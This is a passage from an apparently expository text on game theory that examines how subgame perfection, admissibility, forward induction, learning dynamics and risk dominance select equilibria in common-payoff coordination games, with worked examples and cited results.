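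Subgame perfection also selects the best outcome in the entry game when the players take turns in both states. At state 2 the second player matches the first player's action, so the first player chooses A. At state 1 the first player enters, knowing that the second will see this and enter too. The only equilibrium payoff is 9.

Economists have applied similar reasoning to technology standards. *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination* (Ambrus and Ishii, 2015) describes an early model by Farrell and Saloner in which firms decide one after another whether to switch to a more efficient standard. Backward induction leads them all to switch, whereas firms that decide at the same time can get stuck with the old standard.

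### Where the proof fails for simultaneous moves

The proof relies on one player choosing among continuations. When the players move simultaneously, neither can do this alone, because one picks only the row of the state game and the other only the column. Subgame perfection then requires only a Nash equilibrium in the state game, which is weaker than requiring the maximum over all joint actions.

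A state can then have several equilibrium values. State 2 of the entry game has three: 10 and 4 from its pure equilibria, and about 2.9 from a third equilibrium in which each player chooses A with probability 2/7. Backward induction doesn't determine which of these the players at state 1 should expect.

What each player knows when choosing matters more than the order of moves, so moving second doesn't help a player who can't see the first move. If player 2 must choose without knowing whether player 1 entered, player 2's decision does not begin a subgame, and subgame perfection adds no requirement there.

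### Repeating the same game

Repetition does not remove the bad equilibrium, even though players could use early rounds to show each other what they intend. Suppose two players play the game in Aumann and Sorin's table every round, and both plan to play B forever, regardless of what has happened. A player who tries A once gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and changes nothing afterwards. The plan passes the one-step test after every history, so it is subgame perfect, however patient the players are.

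Repetition also adds equilibria. Lagunoff and Matsui (1995), in *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games*, note that for this table every average payoff from 2/3 to 2 is possible in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The lowest, 2/3, is the payoff when each player plays A with probability 1/3. Markov perfection requires players to condition only on the current state. This game has only one state, so they must play the same one-shot equilibrium every round. That leaves three possible average payoffs, 2/3, 1 and 2, which still include the worst.

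*Folk theorems* describe which payoffs repeated play can support. A player's *minmax* payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on them when they respond as well as possible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that in two-player games, sufficiently patient players can achieve any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. For three or more players, they also required that the players' payoffs can vary independently enough. They used a common-payoff game to show that the result can fail without this condition.

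Three players each choose action A or B. All receive 1 if the three choices match and 0 otherwise. Everyone's minmax payoff is 0, because if two players choose different actions, the third can't produce a match. Without subgame perfection, patient players can have equilibria with average payoffs close to 0. The players follow a schedule in which they rarely match, and if anyone departs from it, the other two choose different actions forever.

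That punishment isn't credible, because it lowers the punishers' payoffs as much as the punished player's, and either punisher could end it by switching. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in this game no subgame perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4 per round.

To see why, let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities with which the players choose the first action in some round. At least two of these, say $p_j$ and $p_k$, must lie on the same side of 1/2. If both are at least 1/2, the remaining player can choose the first action and earn $p_jp_k \ge 1/4$. If both are at most 1/2, that player can choose the second action and earn $(1-p_j)(1-p_k) \ge 1/4$. So at least one player can always secure at least 1/4 in the current round.

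Now let $m$ be the greatest lower bound on the average payoffs of all subgame perfect equilibria. After a deviation, play must continue with a subgame perfect equilibrium, so the future is worth at least $m$. An equilibrium with average payoff $v$ must give the potential deviator no reason to deviate, and so

$$v \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\tfrac14 + \delta m,$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor between rounds. There are equilibria with $v$ as close to $m$ as one likes, which means that $m$ itself satisfies the inequality: $m \ge (1-\delta)/4 + \delta m$, or $m \ge 1/4$.

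The bound is exact because players who each toss a coin in every round match with probability 1/4, and repeating these tosses is a subgame perfect equilibrium. So subgame perfection rules out payoffs below 1/4, but it still allows the players to get 1/4 when they could get 1. The bound depends on discounting. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that without discounting, earlier theorems support every positive payoff up to 1.

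*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) explains why shared payoffs cause this exception. In the usual construction, a player who refuses to take part in a punishment becomes the next target and ends up worse off for refusing. Two players with identical payoffs can't be punished separately, because anything that hurts one hurts the other equally. The paper replaces Fudenberg and Maskin's condition with a weaker one, which requires that no two players' payoffs be the same up to a change of scale and starting point. Every pair of players in a team game violates this weaker condition.

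### Moves that never coincide

Subgame perfection does more to remove bad equilibria when players revise their actions at different times. In *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, Lagunoff and Matsui (1996) study two players with identical payoffs who take turns changing their actions and are paid every period. While one player moves, the other's action stays fixed and visible. Lagunoff and Matsui prove that once the players reach the best pair of actions, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives them the highest payoff from then on, at any discount factor. As the players become more patient, all subgame perfect equilibrium payoffs approach the highest payoff, whichever actions the players start from.

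The table from state 2 of the entry game gives 10 for (A, A), 4 for (B, B) and 0 for a mismatch. Suppose the players are at (B, B) and it is player 1's turn. Staying there forever is worth 4 per period. If player 1 switches to A, both get 0 for one period. If player 2 then follows, both get 10 in every later period, for a discounted average of $10\delta$. Player 1 therefore gains by switching first if $10\delta > 4$, or when the discount factor $\delta$ exceeds 0.4.

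This calculation assumes that player 2 will follow and that both will then stay at A, but in a repeated game they could have other plans. Lagunoff and Matsui discuss a supposed counterexample in which players leave (A, A) and spend a while at (B, B). If the player who should leave first refuses, the plan calls for a longer stay at (B, B). If someone refuses again, the next stay is longer still, and so on without end. Each player would accept the current stay at (B, B) to avoid a longer one.

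Lagunoff and Matsui rule this out with an argument much like the one behind the 1/4 floor. Let $m$ now be the greatest lower bound on what an equilibrium can be worth when the players are at (A, A). Whoever has the move can keep playing A. That secures 10 for the current period and leaves the players at (A, A), where the future is worth at least $m$. So

$$m \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,10 + \delta m, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m \ge 10.$$

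The threats in the supposed counterexample would have to keep getting worse by at least a fixed amount, which is impossible when payoffs are bounded, so (A, A) is safe. A player at B whose partner has moved to A will therefore also move to A, since that brings 10 from then on and anything else brings less. This means a player at (B, B) who switches to A gets at least $10\delta$.

The same reasoning works from any position in a discounted game where players take turns and receive identical payoffs. Let $D$ be the largest amount by which an equilibrium can fall short of the best payoff still attainable. The player on move can always take the first step of a best plan. The shortfall from the next position is at most $D$, which discounting reduces to $\delta D$. The equilibrium must be at least as good as this option, so its shortfall is also at most $\delta D$. So $D \le \delta D$, and since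 $\delta < 1$, $D$ must be 0.

Patience therefore determines whether moving to (A, A) is worth the temporary loss, not whether the players act optimally. With a discount factor of 0.3, two players who start at (B, B) will stay there, which is optimal because leaving would be worth only 3.

Lagunoff and Matsui's results hold for any finite number of players, as long as no two can move at the same moment. But players may need to be more patient when there are more of them. Suppose five players take turns, and each receives 10 if all choose A, 4 if all choose B, and 0 otherwise. The first player to switch from B to A receives 0 for four periods before the fifth player switches. Switching is worthwhile if $10\delta^4 > 4$, so the discount factor must exceed about 0.8, compared with 0.4 for two players.

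The moves can be very close together. In one of Lagunoff and Matsui's examples, chance decides which of two players moves first, the other moves almost immediately, and after a pause both get another turn. This looks nearly the same as simultaneous repetition, but patient players must still end up near the best payoff because the second player can see the first player's move.

Small differences between players' payoffs cause more trouble. Ambrus and Ishii note that, by folk theorems of Dutta and Yoon, most turn-taking games again have a wide range of equilibrium payoffs once players are patient enough. Lagunoff and Matsui give an example in which both players receive 100 at the best pair of actions and 10 at the worse one. If one player leaves the best pair, that player gets 50 and the other gets −200. When players can revise quickly, fear of being left behind can make each try to leave first.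 But Lagunoff and Matsui also show that if patience is first fixed at any sufficiently high level, every equilibrium stays close to the best payoff when the differences are small enough for that level. A team whose rewards are only approximately equal therefore avoids the bad equilibria if the differences are small relative to its impatience.

Takahashi (2005), in *Infinite horizon common interest games with perfect information*, uses a number $K$ to measure how far players' interests may diverge. In a *K-coordination game*, a player who gives up some payoff to punish others can lower their payoffs by at most $K$ times that loss. Takahashi proves that every subgame perfect outcome is efficient if players move one at a time with full information and the payoffs still at stake along an efficient path shrink faster than $K^{-t}$. With identical payoffs, $K$ is 1, and ordinary discounting is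 enough. Roughly speaking, if punishment can hurt others twice as much as the punisher, the payoffs at stake must fall by more than half each period.

### Preparing for a deadline

Players who act only once may also be able to revise their plans beforehand. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) studies these *revision games*. Each player has a prepared action that the other can see, and gets chances to change it at random times. Only the actions in place at the deadline determine the payoffs. Traders on some stock exchanges do something similar when they post and withdraw orders before the market opens.

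Calcagno and colleagues prove that if two players both strictly prefer one pair of actions to all others, they will almost certainly end up playing it, provided the preparation phase is long enough. When players have identical payoffs and there is a single best joint action, this is true for any number of players. The proof again begins by showing that nobody leaves the best joint action, because a player who did might get no chance to return before the deadline.

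Suppose that two players face the table with 10, 4 and 0, that each gets a chance to revise once a minute on average, and that both have prepared B. Close to the deadline, a player facing a mismatch will match the partner's action if a chance arises. After a switch to A, the next chance is equally likely to go to either player, so the pair ends with 10 or 4, or with 0 if no chance comes. With $\tau$ minutes left, the expected payoff from switching is

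$$7\left(1-e^{-2\tau}\right),$$

which exceeds 4 when $\tau$ is greater than about 0.42. The players will therefore abandon B at the first opportunity unless fewer than about 25 seconds remain.

If five minutes remain, a player who prepares A at every opportunity can expect a payoff of at least 9.6. This requires only that the player get one opportunity and the partner get a later one, and the probability that both happen in time is about 96%. Since either player could follow this rule, every equilibrium is worth at least 9.6.

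A prepared action differs from an announcement because it may turn out to be final. Players must also see each other's prepared actions. Calcagno and colleagues observe that otherwise the equilibrium outcomes are those of the one-shot game. If all revisions are simultaneous, repeating any one-shot equilibrium is subgame perfect, so (B, B) can persist until the deadline.

### Planning in turns, acting together

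When teammates can't take turns acting, a planner can still work out their policies in sequence beforehand. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to teams whose members have different partial views of the world. A central planner chooses a decision rule for the first agent, then one for the second given the first, and so on. The agents later carry out their rules simultaneously, without seeing each other's actions.

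Peralez and colleagues prove that this loses nothing. For a single step with $n$ agents, the underlying identity is

$$\max_{(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} Q(a_1,\ldots,a_n) \;=\; \max_{a_1}\max_{a_2}\cdots\max_{a_n} Q(a_1,\ldots,a_n),$$

where each $a_i$ is one agent's decision rule. The order of the agents makes no difference. Splitting the choice gives the planner more steps to work through, but the cost of each value update falls from double exponential to polynomial.

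The nested maximum must take later choices into account, as player 1 does when moving first in the climbing game. A planner who instead improves one player's action while holding the other's fixed can stop at a payoff of 7. The method also does not help agents who plan separately, because they still face the original simultaneous game.

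## Does admissibility remove the bad equilibria?

Subgame perfection leaves two equilibria worth 6 in the entry game. In the one where both players plan to play A in state 2, entering would not lower a player's payoff, and would raise it if the partner entered too. Nash equilibrium doesn't account for that possibility, because it only requires each player's strategy to be a best response to the partner's actual strategy.

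A smaller game shows the same weakness. Two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 |

(B, B) is an equilibrium worth 0, since a player who switches alone still gets 0. But there is no reason to play B, because it earns less than A against a partner who plays A and the same as A against a partner who plays B.

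### Weak dominance and trembling hands

A strategy $\sigma_i$ *weakly dominates* another strategy $s_i$ of the same player if it never earns less and sometimes earns more:

$$u(\sigma_i, s_{-i}) \ge u(s_i, s_{-i}) \;\text{ for every } s_{-i}, \quad\text{with } > \text{ for at least one } s_{-i}.$$

The dominating strategy may be a mixture of several others. *Strict* dominance requires the dominating strategy to earn more in every case. A strategy is *admissible* if no other strategy weakly dominates it. In the table, A weakly dominates B, so players who use only admissible strategies play (A, A).

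Halpern and Pass (2009), in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, attribute a second description of admissibility to David Pearce. A strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best response to some belief that gives every combination of the other players' strategies a positive probability, and so rules none of them out.

Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* tests equilibria by assuming that players may make mistakes, so that every strategy has some small chance of being played. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if, for some pattern of mistakes that shrinks to zero, each player's strategy remains a best response to the others' play, mistakes included. Suppose the partner means to play B but plays A with probability $\varepsilon$. Then A earns $\varepsilon$ and B earns 0, so (B, B) fails the test however small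 $\varepsilon$ is. In one-shot games with two players, an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect exactly when both strategies are admissible.

Dominance also helps in games with no proper subgames, where subgame perfection can't rule out any Nash equilibrium. *Common Reasoning About Admissibility* (Bicchieri and Schulte, 1996) gives a common-payoff example in which player 1 chooses a, b or c. Choosing c ends the game with 0 for both players. After a or b, player 2 chooses left, which gives both players 1, or right, which gives both 0, without knowing whether player 1 chose a or b. Player 2's move therefore doesn't begin a subgame, and the equilibrium in which player 1 chooses c and player 2 plans to choose right is subgame perfect. But right is worse than left whenever player 2 gets to move. Once player 1 rules out right, a and b each guarantee 1, so player 1 rules out c as well.

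### Why strict equilibria survive

In each of these examples, a player can leave the bad equilibrium without lowering the team's payoff. Neither test removes a bad equilibrium if every deviation by a single player would lower that payoff.

Let $s$ be a strict equilibrium. Against $s_{-i}$, every other action of player $i$ earns less than $s_i$, and so does every mixture that includes another action. No other strategy therefore does at least as well as $s_i$ against everything the other players can do, so $s_i$ is admissible. Repeated deletion also leaves $s$ in the game. As long as the other players' actions in $s$ remain, the same comparison shows that $s_i$ is admissible in the smaller game, so no player's action in $s$ can be deleted first.

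The argument for trembles is similar. Let $g$ be the smallest amount that a player loses by deviating alone from $s$, and let $r$ be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the table. If the others make a mistake with total probability $\varepsilon$, a player who deviates loses at least $g$ when they don't and gains at most $r$ when they do. The expected loss is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)g - \varepsilon r$, which is positive for small enough $\varepsilon$.

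The climbing game therefore keeps both of its pure equilibria, the one worth 11 and the one worth 7. In fact, deletion never starts there, because all six actions are admissible. Five are easy to check, since each is the only best response to something: a0 to b0, a1 to b1, b0 to a0, b1 to a1, and b2 to a2. The remaining action, a2, is not a best response to any single column, so a mixture of a0 and a1 might conceivably dominate it. Let the mixture use a0 with probability $p$. To match a2's payoff of 0 in column b0, it needs

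$$11p - 30(1-p) \ge 0, \quad\text{so } p \ge \tfrac{30}{41} \approx 0.73,$$

and to match it in column b1, it needs

$$-30p + 7(1-p) \ge 0, \quad\text{so } p \le \tfrac{7}{37} \approx 0.19.$$

No mixture meets both conditions. A player who is unsure whether the partner will choose b0 or b1 has good reason to play a2.

By the same argument, the equilibrium worth 2 in the penalty game and (B, B) in Aumann and Sorin's table also survive. In *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, van Damme (1991) distinguishes between which agreements are self-enforcing and which one the players are likely to reach. An agreement to play a strict equilibrium is self-enforcing, even if another agreement would give everyone a higher payoff. Removing such an equilibrium requires either a criterion for which agreement the players are likely to reach or a change in the game.

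### Trembles in the entry game

In the entry game, the effect of mistakes at state 1 depends on the plan for state 2. Suppose both players intend to stay out, but the partner enters by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. A player who stays out gets 6. A player who enters gets

$$6(1-\varepsilon) + 9\varepsilon = 6 + 3\varepsilon \quad\text{if A, A follows,}$$
$$6(1-\varepsilon) + 3.6\,\varepsilon = 6 - 2.4\,\varepsilon \quad\text{if B, B follows.}$$

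Small mistakes at state 2 change these amounts slightly but don't change which option is better. So trembles at each state eliminate "stay out, with A, A planned" and leave "stay out, with B, B planned".

The conclusion changes if a mistake replaces a player's whole plan instead of one move. Suppose a partner who means to stay out ends up with "enter, then A" with probability $\alpha$ and "enter, then B" with probability $\beta$. Entering with A then beats staying out only if $9\alpha > 6(\alpha+\beta)$, or $\alpha > 2\beta$. When accidental entrants play B at least half as often as A, staying out is a best response, so this version of the test doesn't remove the outcome 6. The two versions also differ in other games. Blume and Meier (2019) point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that an equilibrium can survive trembles at each move and still use a plan that is weakly dominated when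 players compare whole plans.

### Deleting in rounds

*Iterated admissibility* goes further. It deletes every weakly dominated strategy, looks for strategies that have become weakly dominated in the smaller game, deletes those, and continues until nothing more can go. In the entry game each player has three plans that matter, because a player who stays out never uses the plan for state 2. The values at state 1 are:

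| | Enter, then A | Enter, then B | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enter, then A** | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| **Enter, then B** | 0 | 3.6 | 6 |
| **Stay out** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Staying out weakly dominates "enter, then B", since it earns 6 instead of 0 or 3.6 when the partner enters, and the same when the partner doesn't. Nothing else goes in the first round. "Enter, then A" is the best response to itself, and staying out is the best response to "enter, then B". Deleting "enter, then B" for both players leaves this table:

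| | Enter, then A | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter, then A** | 9 | 6 |
| **Stay out** | 6 | 6 |

Now "enter, then A" weakly dominates staying out. The second round removes staying out, and the optimum is all that remains.

Iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies can't remove a team's best payoff. Suppose a round deletes player 1's part of an optimal joint action. Some surviving strategy does at least as well against player 2's part, so it also achieves the maximum payoff. If the same round deletes player 2's part, similar reasoning gives player 2 a surviving strategy that achieves the maximum against player 1's replacement. The argument requires the players to have identical payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, where they don't, deletion removes the outcome that both players prefer to the one that remains.

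But the process may leave bad outcomes alongside the best one. Reduce the payment for staying out from 6 to 3:

| | Enter, then A | Enter, then B | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enter, then A** | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| **Enter, then B** | 0 | 3.6 | 3 |
| **Stay out** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

"Enter, then B" is now the only best response to itself, because 3.6 is more than 3. Both players entering and playing B is therefore a strict equilibrium, so no round of deletion can remove it. Staying out also survives, because no mixture of the two ways of entering can match its payoff of 3 in both of the first two columns. The mixture would have to use A at least a third of the time to match it in the first column, and at most a sixth of the time to match it in the second. All three plans remain, with equilibrium values of 9, 3.6 and 3.

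The argument works only when the payoff from staying out is at least 3.6 and less than 9. An option in that range helps the team coordinate, even though the players never take it. If the payoff is below 3.6, the option doesn't help, and the players can end up with less than the 6 they were certain to get in the original game.

### Forward induction and burning money

The deletions correspond to an inference that game theorists call *forward induction*. Van Damme describes it as the idea that a player's past behavior may signal what that player knows or intends to do next. A player who reaches state 2 of the original entry game knows that the partner passed up a sure 6. Playing B yields at most 3.6, so the partner must be planning to play A. When staying out yields only 3, entering makes sense with either plan, so the player can't infer the partner's plan from the entry.

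*Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) shows how players can create such a signal when the game doesn't provide one. Before play, player 1 may "burn" some payoff while player 2 watches. Eric van Damme independently proposed the same device in a 1989 paper. One of Ben-Porath and Dekel's examples begins with a common-payoff table that gives 90 if both players choose the first action (here called A), 72 if both choose the second (B), and 0 otherwise.

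Allowing player 1 to burn only one fixed amount is not enough here. Player 1 can secure 40 without burning anything, by playing A with probability 4/9. Burning an amount $b$ and then playing B gives at most $72 - b$, so it is clearly a bad choice only if $b$ is at least 32. After a burn that large, player 2 would infer A, but player 1 would get at most 58. Player 1 could get up to 72 by burning nothing and playing B, so player 2 learns nothing when player 1 burns nothing.

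If player 1 may burn any multiple of 10, the inferences form a chain:

| Amount burned | Most that B can then bring | What player 1 can already secure | Once player 2 infers A, player 1 can secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 40 | 50 |
| 30 | 42 | 50 | 60 |
| 20 | 52 | 60 | 70 |
| 10 | 62 | 70 | 80 |
| 0 | 72 | 80 | 90 |

In each row, playing B would give player 1 less than she can get elsewhere, so player 2 expects A. By the last row, player 2 takes even burning nothing as a sign that player 1 will play A, so they get 90 and destroy nothing. Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that this works in every finite two-player game where player 1's favorite outcome is a strict equilibrium, provided the steps are small enough. Here they must be smaller than 18, the difference between 90 and 72.

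In their model only player 1 bears the cost, so the extended game no longer has identical payoffs. Charging both players would not affect the deletions, because player 2 chooses after the cost is paid, and subtracting the same amount from all of player 2's payoffs does not change how player 2 ranks the options.

The result depends on details that a team might not control, and it can fail when both players can burn at the same moment. In a game that Ben-Porath and Dekel examine, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 6 if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the other player gets 7. If both can burn 1.5, the outcome where both burn and then don't cooperate survives every round of elimination. Each may have hoped that burning would bring cooperation if the other didn't burn. With more than two players, Ben-Porath and Dekel obtain the good outcome if the players signal in sequence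 and each sees only the earlier signals.

The chain of reasoning also fails when choices are continuous. Suppose two players each name a number between 0 and 1, and both receive that number if they match and 0 otherwise. If player 1 burns $b$, player 2 can infer that player 1 will name a number above $b$, but not which one, and all the equilibria remain. Ben-Porath and Dekel find that signaling works again if one treats the game as the limit of versions with finitely many numbers.

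People also might not reason this way. Ben-Porath and Dekel cite Ariel Rubinstein's observation that people don't regard burning money as relevant to the game that follows. The chain above requires player 2 to draw five successive conclusions from sacrifices that player 1 never makes.

### Does the order of deletion matter?

A standard objection to iterated admissibility is that the result can depend on which strategies go first. In this game the first number is player 1's payoff:

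| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

M weakly dominates both U and D. If U is deleted first, R weakly dominates L for player 2, and the players get (3, 1). If D is deleted first, L weakly dominates R, and they get (1, 1). The usual remedy is to delete all dominated strategies of all players in every round. Bicchieri and Schulte argue that this procedure best represents players who all reason about admissibility together.

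The objection doesn't apply to common-payoff games. Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, identified a class of games in which the order of deletion doesn't matter. As Apt explains in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, the condition is that whenever a player is indifferent between two of their own strategies, given what the others do, everyone else is indifferent too. The table above violates this condition because, if player 1 plays M, player 2 gets 1 either way, but player 1 gets 1 or 3. Common-payoff games always meet the condition because all players receive the same payoff, so any order of deletion gives the same final game, apart from the names of strategies and duplicates with identical payoffs.

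### Ruling nothing out, then ruling something out

The other objection is that the reasoning seems inconsistent. A player deletes "enter, then B" in the first round because the partner might do anything, including enter. In the second round, the same player deletes staying out because the partner will not play "enter, then B". The first step requires the player to assign a positive probability to every plan the partner has, but the second seems to require assigning zero to one of them. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, credit Larry Samuelson with raising this difficulty in 1992.

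Their answer is to let a player regard some of the partner's strategies as infinitely less likely than others, but still possible. The player has a ranked list of hypotheses, each a probability distribution over the partner's strategies. The player compares plans under the first hypothesis and uses the next only to break a tie. A player *assumes* that the partner is rational if the player ranks everything a rational partner might do ahead of everything else.

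In the entry game, one such list has the partner staying out first, entering with A second, and entering with B last. Under the first hypothesis, every plan earns 6. The second breaks the tie in favor of "enter, then A", which earns 9 against 6 for staying out. The player still considers the possibility that the partner plays "enter, then B", but it doesn't affect the choice because the second hypothesis has already settled it. In terms of the trembles above, $\beta$ is positive but negligible compared with $\alpha$, so $\alpha > 2\beta$.

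If the player's list instead puts entering with B second and entering with A last, the player breaks the tie by staying out, which earns 6, while the other plans earn 3.6 and 0. Whether this list is compatible with assuming that the partner is rational depends on which beliefs the player thinks the partner could hold. If "enter, then A" is rational for some partner the player considers possible, it has to rank ahead of "enter, then B", which is never rational. If the player considers only partners who hold this same list, staying out is the only rational plan. Two such players each act rationally, assume that the other does too, and so on without end, and they get 6.

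Brandenburger and colleagues call a set of strategies that can arise in this way a *self-admissible set*. The strategies that survive iterated admissibility form one such set, but a game can have others that don't overlap with it. In the entry game, staying out is a self-admissible set. They interpret a restricted range of possible beliefs as the context in which people play, such as their shared history. A team that has seen newcomers enter and play B, but never A, could have good reason to stay out.

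The iterated result requires a *complete* structure, which contains every belief that rules nothing out. In such a structure, players who are rational and assume each other's rationality to $m$ levels can choose exactly the strategies that survive $m+1$ rounds of elimination. The entry game needs two rounds, so one level is enough, meaning that each player is rational and assumes that the other is.

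No fixed number of levels is enough for every game. We can't require all of them either, because Brandenburger and colleagues prove that, in a complete structure satisfying a continuity condition, no player with a real choice can assume rationality at every level. Each level needs its own place in the list of hypotheses, and that list is finite. This doesn't affect the entry game, but it leaves iterated admissibility without a single justification that covers all finite games.

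*Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023) weakens the notion of assuming something, so that a player needs to consider only its possible consequences for payoffs. All the levels can then hold together. Halpern and Pass use only ordinary probabilities. At each level, their player gives positive probability to every strategy compatible with what that level supposes about the others, and a strategy has to pass at every level. A team's shared history can still matter under both approaches. Catonini and De Vito prove that every self-admissible set can still arise when the players consider only a limited range of beliefs.

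### Exploration as trembling

Many learning programs sometimes try random actions, and these trials act like trembles even though the programs don't reason about their partners' rationality. In the table with a single 1, a learner whose partner sometimes tries A will find that A gives a higher average reward than B. In the entry game, once the team has learned to play A, A in state 2, the gain from entering is harder to detect. If a partner who usually stays out enters 5% of the time, entering is worth 6.15 and staying out is worth 6. The gain shrinks in proportion to the partner's exploration, so a team that reduces exploration early may never detect it.

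Exploration can upset even a strict equilibrium because it happens at a definite rate, whereas Selten's mistakes shrink to zero. Suppose player 1 of the climbing game intends a1 but plays a0 and a2 with probability $\varepsilon/2$ each. Player 2 expects $7 - 22\varepsilon$ from b1 and $6 - 3.5\varepsilon$ from b2. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 5.4%, player 2 has a reason to switch from b1 to b2. This moves the intended play from the equilibrium worth 7 to a cell worth 6, and no closer to the outcome worth 11.

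Learners may also fail to reproduce the rounds of deletion. Suppose each player in the entry game gradually shifts weight towards those of the three plans that currently earn more, as in the replicator dynamics from biology. Let both players use "enter, then A" with probability $\alpha$ and "enter, then B" with probability $\beta$. The first plan earns $9\alpha$ from encounters with another entrant and the second earns $3.6\beta$. If $\beta$ starts out more than 2.5 times as large as $\alpha$, "enter, then A" declines faster than "enter, then B", and both die out in favor of staying out. Deletion removes "enter, then B" completely before the players reconsider staying out, whereas the learners abandon it gradually, and "enter, then A" is even rarer by the time they rarely use it.

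Even strict dominance, where a bad action is worse against everything, can take learners a very long time to work through. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, study a two-player game in which each player has $K$ numbered actions. With three actions and a large penalty $c$, the payoffs before rescaling are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 1, −c | 1, −c |
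| **2** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −c |
| **3** | −c, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is not a team game, but both players get their highest payoff at (3, 3), which is also the only equilibrium. Player 1's action 2 strictly dominates action 1. Once player 1's action 1 is deleted, player 2's action 2 dominates action 1, then player 1's action 3 dominates action 2, and finally player 2's action 3 dominates action 2. With $K$ actions the process takes $2K - 2$ steps.

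Wu and colleagues test *no-regret* algorithms, which guarantee that a learner's average payoff eventually comes close to what the best single action would have earned. A large family of these algorithms, including the standard exponential weights method, keeps a running score for each action and favors actions with high scores. For a penalty of at least $3K^2$ and learning rates that never increase, they prove that, with probability at least 1/4, one of the two players assigns the equilibrium action zero probability for the first $3^{K-2}$ rounds. With $K = 20$ actions, that is about 387 million rounds. The result holds even when the learners receive exact information about their expected payoffs.

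The delay arises because an action builds up a high score while the other player is still using the actions that make it profitable. Once the other player stops, undoing that score takes a number of rounds proportional to the time already spent, so each step multiplies the total. The problem remains under a stronger guarantee, *no swap regret*, which also compares the learner with one who had replaced each use of some action with another. With ten actions and a penalty of 10, Wu and colleagues calculate that one of the best such algorithms could run for $10^{13}$ rounds and meet its guarantee without ever playing the equilibrium.

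Their own algorithm, Exp3-DH, gradually discounts old rewards so that a formerly good action loses its advantage sooner. It also plays uniformly random actions a slowly shrinking share of the time. When all players use it, they almost stop playing iteratively dominated actions within polynomially many rounds, with high probability. This guarantee covers strict dominance, where the better action's advantage is at least a fixed size at each step. Weak dominance ensures no such minimum. In the entry game, for example, the advantage of entering with A over staying out vanishes as the partner stops entering.

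## Do payoff dominance and risk dominance disagree when payoffs are shared?

Subgame perfection and admissibility are *refinements*, which test whether each player would keep to an equilibrium that the others are expected to play. Every strict equilibrium passes these tests. A *selection criterion* compares the equilibria that pass and picks one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out the best-known theory of this kind in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). They wanted a rule that picks one equilibrium in every game using only the game's mathematical structure, and they used two criteria.

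One equilibrium *payoff dominates* another if it gives every player a higher payoff. In a game with two players and two actions each, one equilibrium *risk dominates* the other if multiplying what each player would lose by deviating from it alone gives a larger product.

In the stag hunt, (Stag, Stag) pays each hunter 4 and (Hare, Hare) pays each 2, so (Stag, Stag) payoff dominates. But a hunter who alone switches from Stag to Hare gets 3, a loss of 1, while a hunter who alone switches from Hare to Stag gets 0, a loss of 2. The product of the two hunters' losses is 1 at (Stag, Stag) and 4 at (Hare, Hare), so (Hare, Hare) risk dominates.

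The products reflect how confident a player has to be that the partner will choose Stag before choosing it too. If the partner chooses Stag with probability $q$, Stag has an expected payoff of $4q$ and Hare has $2 + q$, so Stag is better only if $q$ exceeds 2/3. A player with no idea what the partner will do should choose Hare. When the criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten give payoff dominance priority, so their theory selects (Stag, Stag).

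The conflict arises because a hunter's choice affects the partner's payoff in a way that has no bearing on the partner's own decision. A hunter who goes for hares gets 3 if the partner chooses Stag and 2 otherwise. Suppose we subtract 3 from each hunter's payoff whenever the partner chooses Stag. The same amount comes off both of the hunter's options, so every best response stays the same. The result is a team game:

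| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 0 | 2 |

The two games give the players identical incentives, and (Hare, Hare) is risk dominant in both. In the team game, it is also the best outcome.

### Two players, two actions

The criteria never conflict in a common-payoff game of this size. Let (A, A) and (B, B) be equilibria worth $a$ and $b$, with $a > b$:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
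| **A** | $a$ | $c$ |
| **B** | $d$ | $b$ |

A player who deviates alone from either equilibrium brings about one of the two mismatches, worth $c$ or $d$. The losses are therefore $a-c$ and $a-d$ at (A, A), and $b-c$ and $b-d$ at (B, B). Since (B, B) is an equilibrium, its losses can't be negative, and each loss at (A, A) is larger than the corresponding one at (B, B). So

$$(a-c)(a-d) > (b-c)(b-d),$$

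and the better equilibrium also risk dominates.

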